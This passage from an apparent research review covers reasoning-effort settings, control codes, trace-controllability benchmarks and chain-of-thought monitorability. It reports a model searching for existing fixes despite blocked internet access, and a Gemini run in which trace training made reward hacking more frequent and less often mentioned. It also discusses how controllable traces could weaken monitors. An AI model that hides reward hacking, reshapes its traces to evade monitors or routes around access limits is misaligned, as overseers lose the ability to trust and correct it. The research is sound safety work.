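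In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher effort settings make models do unnecessary work. They ran eight models on mathematics, science and programming tasks and examined the tasks that each model solved at every effort level. Even on these tasks, higher effort generally cost more, by as much as 42 times. Sun and colleagues describe effort as closer to a "fixed multiplier" on computation than to a limit, which would let a model stop early on these tasks at any setting. On real software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest level tested.

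These costs depend on the number of calls as well as trace length. GPT-5.6-sol went from 14.7 to 28.4 calls per repair, and each call reprocessed the task's growing history. The two findings may conflict less than they seem, because a programming task leaves far more room for extra work than an arithmetic problem does.

Differences in training could matter too. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to follow effort keywords in its system prompt, while the developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, penalized it for exceeding a token budget. Qwen3 doesn't need to obey its budgets, because a program interrupts its reasoning when the budget runs out. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* that such enforced limits controlled reasoning length more directly than requests in the prompt, which worked only for some models.

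Turning reasoning off can also have unexpected results. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. On the AIME 2026 problems, GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy fell from 89.7% at low effort to 7.3% with reasoning off, as expected if it had stopped reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% with reasoning off, higher than its 72.3% at low effort. It could hardly have solved that many competition problems without writing out any steps, so it probably reasoned in its visible answers.

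Effort also changes how a model works, which token counts don't show. In the software repairs, the project's history sometimes contained the finished fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, it still tried to look up an answer online on 9.1% and 68.2% of tasks, respectively. Each model attempted each of the 44 repairs only once per level, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. Raising the effort level to get more careful reasoning would often have led the model to search for an existing solution.

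## Can a model take its style from the question instead of the field?

GPT-5.4 reasoned briefly at low effort even on very hard logic problems, so a model can follow a setting that doesn't suit the question. A student trained only to imitate may do this less reliably. If nearly every hard problem in its training data comes with a long trace, the student can predict a long trace from the problem without relying much on the control field. In 2022, Microsoft researchers described this weakness in models that wrote headlines and advertisements.

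### The headline experiment

Chai and colleagues trained BART, a small language model, to write headlines for news articles. They put a control code before each article, "long" if the headline was over 55 characters and "short" otherwise. A program counted the characters, so the codes contained no errors.

The article also helped predict the headline's length. A classifier given only the article correctly predicted "short" or "long" for 73% of held-out articles, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines. Articles that mentioned "usa today" also tended to have long headlines, while those that mentioned "petfinder" tended to have short ones. This is a form of confounding, because the code and the article vary together and the training data don't cleanly separate their effects.

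Chai and colleagues then had the model write both a short and a long headline for each test article. It obeyed 89.6% of the requests that matched the real headline's length, but only 64.1% of the counterfactual ones. They found smaller gaps in two other tasks, writing the next sentence of a meta-review (a summary of a paper's peer reviews) and writing search ads.

| Task | Attribute | Guessed from the input | Most common value | Matching requests obeyed | Counterfactual requests obeyed |
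|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 2 lengths | 73% | 64% | 89.6% | 64.1% |
| Meta-reviews | 9 sentence types | 33% | 13% | 90% | 75% |
| Search ads | 9 selling points | 36% | 23% | 76% | 65% |

Part of the headline gap may arise simply because the model was bad at writing short headlines, whatever the article. Most real headlines were long, so most matching requests were for long headlines and most counterfactual ones were for short headlines. But this can explain at most 13 of the 25.5 points, even if the model obeyed every request for a long headline. The article must account for the rest, either because the model learned to rely on it or because some stories are hard to fit into 55 characters.

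During training, a model can often infer the right headline length from the article alone. If an article predicts a long headline with 95% certainty, a model that ignores the code still picks the right length 95% of the time, so the code lowers the loss mainly on the other 5%.

### Does the question predict the reasoning trace?

Hard problems probably get long traces with many branches, so a student could infer a high search depth from the problem and ignore the field. This is an inference from the main experiment, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it in Control-R. They do say that their model learns during training when deep reasoning is necessary. This is useful when the user has no preference, but it could override a request for shallow reasoning.

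In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) show that the question often predicts the length of the response. They studied three reasoning models, two of them at two effort levels, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the other models and settings solved it. They also trained simple predictors on a small language model's internal activations after it had read the question. The table shows how much of the variation in length (on a logarithmic scale) each method explained.

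| Problems | Difficulty alone (median) | Predictor using only the question (range) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, mathematics | 57% | 41–51% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 54% | 71–75% |
| CodeContests, programming | 45% | 35–52% |
| APPS, programming | 38% | 54–68% |
| Omni-MATH, mathematics | 33% | 66–73% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 17% or less | 26–62% |

Difficulty is a weak predictor of length on the knowledge questions, but the question still predicts some of the variation in length. A student could therefore pick up cues other than difficulty, such as the subject or format of the problem.

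A reasoning model seems to use such a prediction itself. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, examined QwQ-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A linear formula predicted the length of a trace from the model's activations just before its first reasoning token, with a correlation above 0.8. They then computed the average difference between the activations for hard and easy problems. Adding this difference to the model's activations lengthened the traces, and subtracting it shortened them. Control-R's student learned largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it may have acquired a similar mechanism.

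The link is weaker with other measures of difficulty. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), the trace lengths of five reasoning models correlated at only 0.16 to 0.30 with the time people took on the same visual puzzles. The link can also disappear on unfamiliar problems. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 500,000 mazes, each with the steps of a standard search algorithm as its trace. The model's traces were roughly as long as the algorithm's on new mazes of the same kind, but the two lengths were unrelated on a different kind of maze. This is a good reason not to treat trace length as a measure of effort, but the confounding remains because it comes from patterns in the training data.

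Sampling several traces per question helps only if they differ enough. In Milios and Pal's data, 71–99% of the variation in length was between problems rather than between samples for the same problem. Hassid and colleagues' longest traces were about 3.3 times as long as their shortest for the same question. Across LiveCodeBench problems, a single model's outputs near the top of the range were 11 to 121 times as long as those near the bottom.

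Discarding wrong answers may narrow the range further. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, on questions Qwen3 models solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest for responses of about the usual length and fell for much shorter or longer ones. A correctness filter would therefore tend to remove the unusually short or long traces that a student needs to learn counterfactual requests.

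All of these results concern length, and search depth could be more or less predictable from the question than length is. Anyone with Control-R's annotated data could check by training a classifier to predict each field's value from the question alone. The student's behavior would also be evidence. If the student relies on the question, changing the field's value should have the most effect on problems of middling difficulty, where the depth is hard to predict from the question. If it ignores the value, changing it should have no effect on any problem.

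### A tag that worked despite confounding

A control can still work when the fine-tuning data confounds it with the question. In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 easy problems with short answers and 4,000 hard problems with long traces from DeepSeek-R1. All the easy problems were tagged "[Easy]" and all the hard ones "[Hard]", so the data contained no counterfactual examples. After training the model further with reinforcement learning, they forced it to start its responses with a particular tag. "[Easy]" shortened its responses to AIME problems by 90–94%, and "[Hard]" made its responses to easier problems much longer.

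Reinforcement learning may explain much of this obedience. The model chose its own tag for each attempt, so it could try both tags on the same problem, and it was rewarded for brevity after "[Easy]". Control-R had no such stage. The tag also came first in the response, and the two styles came from different models, which probably made the styles easy to tell apart. Testing the model before reinforcement learning would show how well it obeyed the tag after imitation alone.

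### Resampling the rare combinations

Chai and colleagues tried two ways to make the attribute less predictable from the input. One was inverse propensity resampling, which draws a new training set from the old one and favors unusual combinations of input and attribute. A classifier estimates each example's propensity, p(a|x), which is the probability of its attribute given its input. The example's weight in the draw is 1/p(a|x).

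Suppose a dataset has 100 hard and 100 easy problems with one trace each, and we draw 200 traces from it with replacement.

| Combination | Traces | p(a\|x) | Weight of each trace | Expected number after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, long trace | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 50 |
| Hard problem, short trace | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| Easy problem, long trace | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 |
| Easy problem, short trace | 80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 |

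Difficulty no longer predicts length, so a student has to use the field to predict it. But the 50 short traces for hard problems are copies of only ten originals, which the student may memorize, and more than half of the 90 long traces for hard problems will probably never be drawn.

Resampling also copies labeling errors. When short traces are rare, many of the traces labeled "short" may really be long, and resampling would give them the same large weight as the real short ones. Chai and colleagues suspect that such errors hurt resampling in the meta-review and advertising tasks, where people or classifiers assigned the labels.

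Weighting on all eleven fields at once makes the weights much less stable. If we treat the fields as independent given the question, the propensity of a whole control string is the product of eleven probabilities. If each value in one string is half as likely as the corresponding value in another, the first string gets 2¹¹, or 2,048, times the weight. A few traces with unlikely control strings could dominate the new dataset, so balancing one or two fields at a time would be safer.

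### Writing the missing versions

The other remedy, feedback-aware self-training (FAST), creates new examples instead of copying old ones.

1. Train a model on the original data with control codes.
2. For each input, have this model write an output for every code except the one the input already has.
3. Run a classifier on the new outputs and discard those that don't match the requested code.
4. Add the remaining outputs to the original data and train again.

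The filter discarded 38% of the new headlines, 25% of the meta-review sentences and 40% of the ads, about as many as expected from the earlier obedience tests. Without the filter, obedience was 7 to 12 percentage points lower than with full FAST, and the model did worse on headlines than one trained on the original data.

These are the shares of requests obeyed after each treatment:

| Task | Original data | Resampling | FAST |
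|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 78.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Meta-reviews | 76.5% | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| Search ads, scored by a classifier | 68.1% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| Search ads, scored by people | 52.1% | 51.7% | 58.4% |

Resampling did little for headlines and ads, and human judges found no improvement in the ads. On meta-reviews, resampling scored below the baseline, but its score varied so much between training runs (71.2 ± 6.8) that the decline may not be real. Duplicate examples seem to be part of the problem. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headline examples without repeats, obedience was 74.2% with resampling and 71.9% with a random draw of the same size.

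FAST improved obedience on all three tasks, but the classifier scores probably exaggerate the gains. For meta-reviews and ads, the same classifier filtered the training data and scored the finished model, so the model may have learned the classifier's quirks. Human judges found a gain of 6.3 points on ads, about half the 12.4 points the classifier measured. The result for headlines doesn't have this problem because a program measured their length.

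To apply FAST to reasoning, a developer could ask the student for shallow traces on hard problems and deep traces on easy ones. A different annotator would then check the depth, and a grader would check the answer. If only one attempt in ten passed both checks, each new example would require about ten traces of perhaps thousands of tokens each, whereas a headline needs only a few words.

Some questions and field values shouldn't be paired. Chai and colleagues note that FAST assumes every attribute suits every input, and that a model asked to describe the authors' rebuttal may invent one if there was none. Training on a simple sum labeled "error_correction: 9" could likewise teach a student model to make mistakes so that it can correct them.

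### Should both styles come from the same questions?

FAST pairs each input with several outputs in different styles. Wang and colleagues seem to have found that the opposite approach helped their think/no-think switch, since their Qwen model wrote shorter no-think outputs when the full traces and the direct answers came from different questions. With 80,000 examples, for instance, the average no-think output on MATH500 fell from 1,086 tokens to 885, though accuracy in that mode also fell, from 63.2% to 56.1%.

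The two results are compatible, because there is no confounding as long as the question doesn't predict the style, whether or not the data is paired. If Wang and colleagues divided the questions between the two modes at random, the question didn't predict the mode in either version of their data, so pairing had no confounding to remove. Chai and colleagues started with data in which the input did predict the style.

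The unpaired data also covered about twice as many questions. Most of the advantage disappears when Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen are arranged by number of questions.

| Questions (approximate) | Responses per question | No-think tokens, MATH500 | No-think tokens, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 1,598 | 2,561 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1,438 | 2,584 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 943 | 1,913 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 1,086 | 2,086 |

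Doubling the number of questions shortened the outputs considerably, while adding a second response to the same questions made little difference. But for Llama on MATH500, adding a second response to each of 40,000 questions shortened no-think outputs from 1,097 tokens to 900, nearly as much as doubling the number of questions did (to 865).

FAST also had more data, because it kept all the original headlines and added roughly 55,000 new ones. But more data can't be the whole explanation, since adding the unfiltered headlines lowered obedience.

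The experiments also measured different things. Chai and colleagues counted how many requests the model obeyed, while Wang and colleagues reported average length and accuracy, which don't show how many outputs didn't match the switch. Neither experiment used graded ratings of long traces, so neither shows how to pair reasoning data for a model like Control-R.

A direct test would start with a dataset in which difficulty predicts search depth. One student would train on that dataset as it is. A second would train on data with one trace per question, in which easy and hard problems have the same spread of depths. A third would train on paired data, with a shallow and a deep trace for every question. All three would get the same number of examples. Because the paired data would cover half as many questions as the one-trace data, a fourth student should train on the one-trace data cut to that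 number of questions. The researchers would then request shallow traces for hard problems and deep traces for easy ones, and count how often each student obeyed.

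## Do reasoning models follow plain instructions about how to reason?

A user can also ask for a kind of reasoning in ordinary words, such as "reason in French" or "don't use commas", instead of using tags or control strings. Trace controllability is how often a model follows such an instruction in its reasoning trace. It is easier to measure than obedience to a field such as search_depth, because a program can check most of these instructions without an annotator. Most models tested by mid-2026 did badly, even when they could follow the same instructions in their visible answers.

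### Instructions that a program can check

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with six kinds of instruction. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to AIME problems and graduate-level science. The instructions were to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals, or avoid commas. Each instruction applied to the reasoning trace in one run and to reasoning written in the visible answer in another.

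Six open models followed instructions in an average of 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of their visible answers. The best model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, followed them in 25.0% of its traces and 78.7% of its answers. No model wrote a trace in JSON or in capitals. GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its visible answers, so an inability to write JSON doesn't explain the failure in its traces.

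Some of the compliance may be accidental. DeepSeek-R1 followed every language instruction, and the lowest score any model got on them was 27%. A model that always reasoned in English would have scored about the same as that lowest score, because 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English. The word limits were set so that GPT-OSS-120B would meet them about 20% of the time even if it ignored them.

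Models complied less on the question sets where they got more answers wrong. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78 across models, and it stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for trace length. But each model's correlation rests on only five question sets, so the exact figure is unreliable.

When a model failed, Kwon and colleagues pointed out the mistake and let it try again. This raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Compliance rose partly because second attempts were shorter, which made the word limit easier to meet.

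### Longer traces are harder to control

OpenAI and university researchers built a larger test, CoT-Control, with more than 13,000 tasks. CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. Each task combines a problem with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters, leaving out a word that matters to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI's March 2026 post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The traces often included a statement that the model was breaking the instruction, followed by further violations.

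Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell when models reasoned for longer. Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, and a single slip counts as failure. If the slips are independent, the chance that a whole trace complies is

$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.90 \quad\text{for 10 sentences,}\qquad 0.99^{200}\approx 0.13 \quad\text{for 200.}$$

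Controllability also fell with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 at different points in its training on mathematics, and its controllability score dropped by more than a factor of ten. This would fit an explanation that Kwon and colleagues suggest. This kind of training rewards correct final answers, and developers pay little attention to the traces, so nothing teaches the model to keep following instructions in its traces.

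OpenAI used an automatic search to find prompt wording that made models more compliant, but the gains transferred poorly to kinds of instruction the search hadn't covered.

### Nearly every trace starts with "Okay"

An instruction can affect a model slightly even when the model fails to follow it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to the opening of a reasoning trace. With no instruction about reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as the first token, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gave it 99.52%. When the prompt asked for a different kind of reasoning, such as reasoning in Spanish or all capitals, these probabilities fell only to 99.40% and 98.48%.

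They then looked at failed traces for four instructions that a model can break with its first word: writing in capitals, replacing letters with similar-looking digits, putting a marker before each sentence, and numbering the sentences. For both models and all four instructions, adding the instruction raised the average probability of a compliant opening, but that probability always stayed below 0.25%.

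The instruction had therefore changed the model's predictions with almost no visible effect on its text. A researcher who read only the finished traces would conclude that the instruction had no effect. Similarly, Control-R-32B might assign slightly different probabilities when a control field is set to "search_depth: 2" rather than "search_depth: 8", but write much the same trace.

As with control fields, the first tokens matter most, because later text tends to continue in the style of the opening. When Van Deventer and colleagues changed how reasoning traces opened, models followed instructions to add or restyle text much more often, but compliance with instructions to leave something out generally improved less.

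GLM-5.2, another open model, responded more to instructions. It began 77.7% of its traces with "The question" when it had no instruction and 30.0% when it had one. It scored about 50% for compliance overall.

### Training on edited traces

For Control-R's training data, GPT-4o rated traces that had already been written. Kwon and colleagues instead chose an instruction at random and edited a trace to fit it. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the original traces, scripts made the simple changes, such as capitalizing the text, and GPT-4o did the translating and shortening. About 95% of the edited traces followed their instructions.

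In this data, the labels are nearly always right and the instruction can't be guessed from the question. This avoids two problems that could have weakened Control-R's fields.

After training on 238 of these examples, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance on ReasonIF rose from 11% to 27%, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With all 953 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. But the training and the test used the same six kinds of instruction, so the model could have learned to follow each of those six without getting better at following instructions about reasoning in general.

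METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a test of this in April 2026. In *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability*, Nishimura-Gasparian trained models on instructions from ReasonIF, then tested them on instructions from CoT-Control.

1. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each answered a set of prompts with no instruction about reasoning.
2. Scripts edited the traces to follow four of the instructions by capitalizing all letters, deleting commas, wrapping the text in JSON or adding a disclaimer at the end. GPT-4.1 translated traces for the language instruction and shortened them for the word limit, which was 70% of the original length.
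3. Each model then trained on its own edited traces, with the matching instruction now in the prompt. The training used LoRA, as Control-R's did.
4. After 240 examples, Nishimura-Gasparian tested the models on all of ReasonIF and on 900 question-answering tasks from CoT-Control.

Average compliance on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The two GPT-OSS models gained more than the two Qwen models. The largest improvements were on instructions to use a particular letter case, avoid certain words, or add given sentences. Writing in capitals appears in both tests, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 points, so most of the improvement was on instructions that the models hadn't been trained on.

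Compliance fell on two instructions. One, from CoT-Control, asked the model to think about something else instead of reasoning about the question. Nishimura-Gasparian looked at an example where the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B did worse than the original, but wasn't sure why.

The other was ReasonIF's word limit, which is odd because the models had trained on word limits. Kwon and colleagues also saw word-limit compliance fall after training on 238 examples, though it recovered to 38% with the full set. A word limit may take more data to learn because capital letters appear in every line of a training example, while compliance with a word limit depends on the length of the whole trace. If the instructions were evenly split, only about 40 of 240 examples would include a word limit.

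Compliance can also make the reasoning worse. In one trace, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B put "meow" between its words as instructed but wrote no coherent reasoning. Across all the tasks, the effect on accuracy was mixed. Both before and after fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS models generally complied less at higher effort levels.

Nishimura-Gasparian lists several caveats. AI companies are unlikely to train directly for controllability, so the setup is somewhat unrealistic. The two tests have a similar structure, which may make the improvement look more general than it is. The experiment also didn't cover long conversations or agents that use tools.

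Nishimura-Gasparian argues that training on 240 examples probably brought out an ability the models already had. Van Deventer and colleagues' results fit this view, since their models had registered the instructions before any extra training. However, obedience rose only to 8.8%, which is far from reliable, and 240 examples are too few to show what a dataset the size of Control-R's could achieve.

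### Better privacy, worse mathematics

Training models to follow instructions in their reasoning traces can help protect private data. Reasoning models often copy names or passwords into their traces even when told not to, and an attacker can sometimes trick a model into revealing its trace. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general training in following instructions would reduce these leaks.

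GPT-OSS-120B rewrote DeepSeek-R1's traces for school mathematics problems to match random instructions. These instructions specified a format, such as a bullet-point plan; a style, such as the voice of Albert Einstein; or a type of reasoning, such as deduction. None of them mentioned privacy.

The versions that followed instructions best in their traces became much worse at following them in their answers. For Qwen3-8B, compliance in answers fell from 87% to 47% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. To avoid this, Puerto and colleagues trained two sets of LoRA adapters, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switched between them when the model finished thinking. This brought compliance in answers back to 86%.

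The table compares each original model with the version that switches. PasswordEval tests whether a model keeps passwords out of its traces and answers, and whether it keeps confidential information out of its traces. A higher privacy score means fewer leaks.

| Model | Traces: instructions followed (IFEval) | Privacy score (PasswordEval) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.9% → 56.1% | 42.1 → 22.6 | 28.3% → 14.8% |
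| Qwen3 4B | 35.9% → 65.3% | 41.2 → 54.1 | 40.8% → 21.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.3% → 76.3% | 41.1 → 85.1 | 41.0% → 22.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.2% → 68.4% | 41.2 → 93.1 | 45.0% → 28.0% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 39.1% → 41.7% | 27.1 → 51.7 | 34.9% → 19.6% |
| Phi 4 14B | 41.6% → 46.6% | 74.4 → 90.4 | 40.7% → 25.8% |

Privacy improved in every model except the smallest. On PEEP, a second privacy test based on real conversations with chatbots, all six improved, by 23 points on average. (One table in the paper gives Qwen3 8B a PEEP score of 87.85, which is the 14B model's score. The reported average only works with the 65.68 listed elsewhere.)

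Mathematics accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points in every model. Puerto and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the training set, which had only 1,000 examples of instructions for reasoning traces, and partly to a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions that other researchers have also found.

Another possible cause is shorter reasoning. The training traces solved easy problems, so the models may have learned to write less. A shorter trace gives a model fewer chances to leak a password and less room to solve a competition problem. Results from the two Phi models weakly support this explanation. Their privacy scores rose by 16 and 25 points while their compliance on IFEval hardly changed, although their compliance rose more than that on a mathematics-based test. Comparing trace lengths before and after training would help settle the question.

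### The jump in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now includes CoT-Control results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Because longer traces are harder to control, the cards give scores for traces of a particular length. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports the figures from the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, and the latest figures here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Nishimura-Gasparian gives scores for three earlier models without stating a length.

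| Model | Trace length | Traces that complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not stated | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | not stated | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | not stated | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The rows don't form a single trend. GPT-5.2 appears with both 15.4% and 0.2%, probably in large part because 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens) is a long trace. The last three rows are comparable with each other and show a very large increase between models released within the same year.

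GPT-6 Astra improved on all eight types of instruction and all three question sets that OpenAI reports. One physics problem came with an instruction to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout the trace. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to comply, GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it, and GPT-6 Astra wrote out the whole calculation in alternating case. All three models got the right answer.

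Controllability rose during GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened with OLMo 3, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. It is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces and that architecture changes weren't responsible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning and training on model-written data as factors that can increase controllability. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a trace harder to control, and the March results can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

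High controllability may also be older than OpenAI's figures suggest. Cheng (2026) says in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoT-Control than all current models. The model came out before the test existed, so nobody noticed at the time.

### Why overseers prefer traces that don't obey

People and automated monitors read reasoning traces to catch misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach promising but imperfect, and warns that it may not last. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its trace.

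A user who sets a control field wants the trace to change on request, but an overseer wants it to reflect how the model reached its answer, regardless of any request. In March, OpenAI called low controllability "a feature, not a bug" because a trace that the model can reshape at will is weaker evidence of what the model did.

Concern about monitorability has grown since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) said that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces, although it calls controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

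The evidence that more controllable reasoning is harder to monitor is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's traces are more controllable than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less informative to monitors. But OpenAI attributes most of the loss in monitorability to GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces, and the gap narrows when OpenAI compares longer traces of equal length. Controllability may therefore have had little effect. If length is the main factor, a user who requests a low search depth or effort level could also make a model harder to monitor, because there would be less text to read.

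Van Deventer and colleagues compared controllability with monitorability across twelve models. In a physics test, a monitor had to identify from the trace which theorems a model had used. Traces were more informative for models that were better at adding or restyling text (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), but less informative for models that were better at leaving out a word or avoiding the first person (−0.55 and −0.37).

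That pattern makes sense, because leaving things out is closer to what overseers worry about. But it didn't hold on every test: all the correlations were positive on a test of moral judgments, and they were weak on several others. Twelve models are also too few for firm conclusions, particularly as most of them scored nearly the same on some tests. Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuned models could provide more direct evidence, but the April experiment didn't measure their monitorability.

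Putting training pressure on traces carries a separate risk, because the model may become less likely to mention reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score). Cheng quotes a Google safety document for Gemini 4 Argon about a small experimental run in which training acted directly on the traces. Signs of reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, words related to hacking became 61% less common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the traces were hidden from training, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Puerto and colleagues chose supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning partly to avoid this kind of effect.

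Obedience to control fields is similarly hard to measure. If a user sets "error_detection: 0" and the new trace contains no checks, the model may have stopped checking its work, or it may have kept checking without writing the checks down. An annotator who reads only the trace would give both cases the same score.

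## Which training methods make a model obey more closely?

Fine-tuning on labeled traces does not check whether the student's own traces match the requested values. FAST partly addresses this by filtering new training examples for obedience. Other methods score the model's responses during training, amplify the field's effect during generation, or route the control signal separately through the model. The best evidence on reasoning traces comes from rewards for length and from separate parameters for think and no-think modes. Neither shows that a model can learn to obey a field such as search_depth.

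### Scoring the model's own responses

SteerLM 2.0, which *HelpSteer2* introduced in 2024, addresses the original SteerLM method's failure to enforce the requested attributes. Its target is the ideal model described earlier, which reweights an ordinary language model's responses y to a prompt x by how likely each one is to receive the requested ratings a. The formula follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid a,x)=\frac{P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)}\propto P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

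The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities.

Suppose a model normally writes deep traces for a hard problem 90% of the time and shallow ones 10% of the time. A user requests a depth of 2, a rating that 60% of shallow traces and 2% of deep traces would receive. Multiplying these rates gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for shallow traces and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for deep ones, so the target is to write a shallow trace 0.06/(0.06 + 0.018), or 77%, of the time.

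To train toward the target, the NVIDIA team had the original SteerLM model, Q′, write ten responses to each prompt. Each response gets a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}$$

The weight is large if the target favors the response more than Q′ does. The model being trained, Q, gets a similar set of weights, $b_i = Q(y_i \mid a,x)/Q'(y_i \mid a,x)$. After scaling both sets to add up to 1, training moves Q's parameters in the direction

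$$\sum_i (w'_i-b'_i)\,\nabla \log Q(y_i \mid a,x)$$

where ∇ marks the change that would most increase a response's log-probability. Responses with w′ above b′ become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

If Q′ writes three shallow traces and seven deep ones, each shallow trace has a scaled weight of about 0.26 and each deep one about 0.03. Q starts as a copy of Q′, so every b′ is initially 0.1. Training therefore makes the shallow traces more likely and the deep ones less likely.

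Over two rounds of 20,000 prompts each, the MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 to 8.24 and then to 8.28. The team also used MT-Bench to choose which model version to keep, which can inflate small gains. Two other tests of chat quality showed no improvement. All three tests measure answer quality, and the team trained with only one set of requested values, so the results don't show whether obedience improved.

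The method also requires 200,000 responses and ratings per round, and the team tried it only on chat. Long reasoning traces could make the weights unstable. If the average gap between the models' log-probabilities differs by 0.001 per token between two 10,000-token traces, their weights differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. One trace out of ten could then receive nearly all the weight.

### Steering tokens and preferences

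*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) trains models to produce attributes in chosen proportions, such as equal numbers of male and female nurses over many responses. The model begins each response with a steering token that stands for one attribute value. One part of the loss trains the model to pick these tokens in the right proportions. The other part, a preference loss on examples marked as desirable or undesirable, is meant to make the text match its token.

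The undesirable examples don't quite serve that purpose. If the desirable example is a "male" token followed by text about a man, the undesirable one is a "female" token followed by text about a woman. Both texts match their tokens, so the preference loss never directly penalizes a mismatch. For a control string, a more useful undesirable example would pair a request for a shallow trace with a deep trace.

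The method still worked well on short responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between the requested and actual proportions was 0.085, compared with 0.135 after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the preference loss raised the gap from 0.09 to 0.28 on one dataset, but slightly lowered it on two of the other five.

Longer text was harder to control. When the models wrote stories about a day in the life of someone with a given job, the method improved control over sentiment but not gender. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between jobs and genders are harder to override in longer text. Similarly, a model could produce a deeper trace than requested when a problem is hard. Training takes fairly little compute because it uses LoRA. However, these experiments didn't include reasoning traces, and the overall proportions can be correct even when individual texts don't match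 their tokens.

### Rewarding the requested length

Reinforcement learning can reward obedience directly. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, added a sentence such as "Let's spend 40% effort" to each mathematics question. The model attempted the question 16 times and earned a reward of 1 for a trace only if the answer was correct and

$$\text{length}<r\times 2.5\times \text{average length of correct traces}$$

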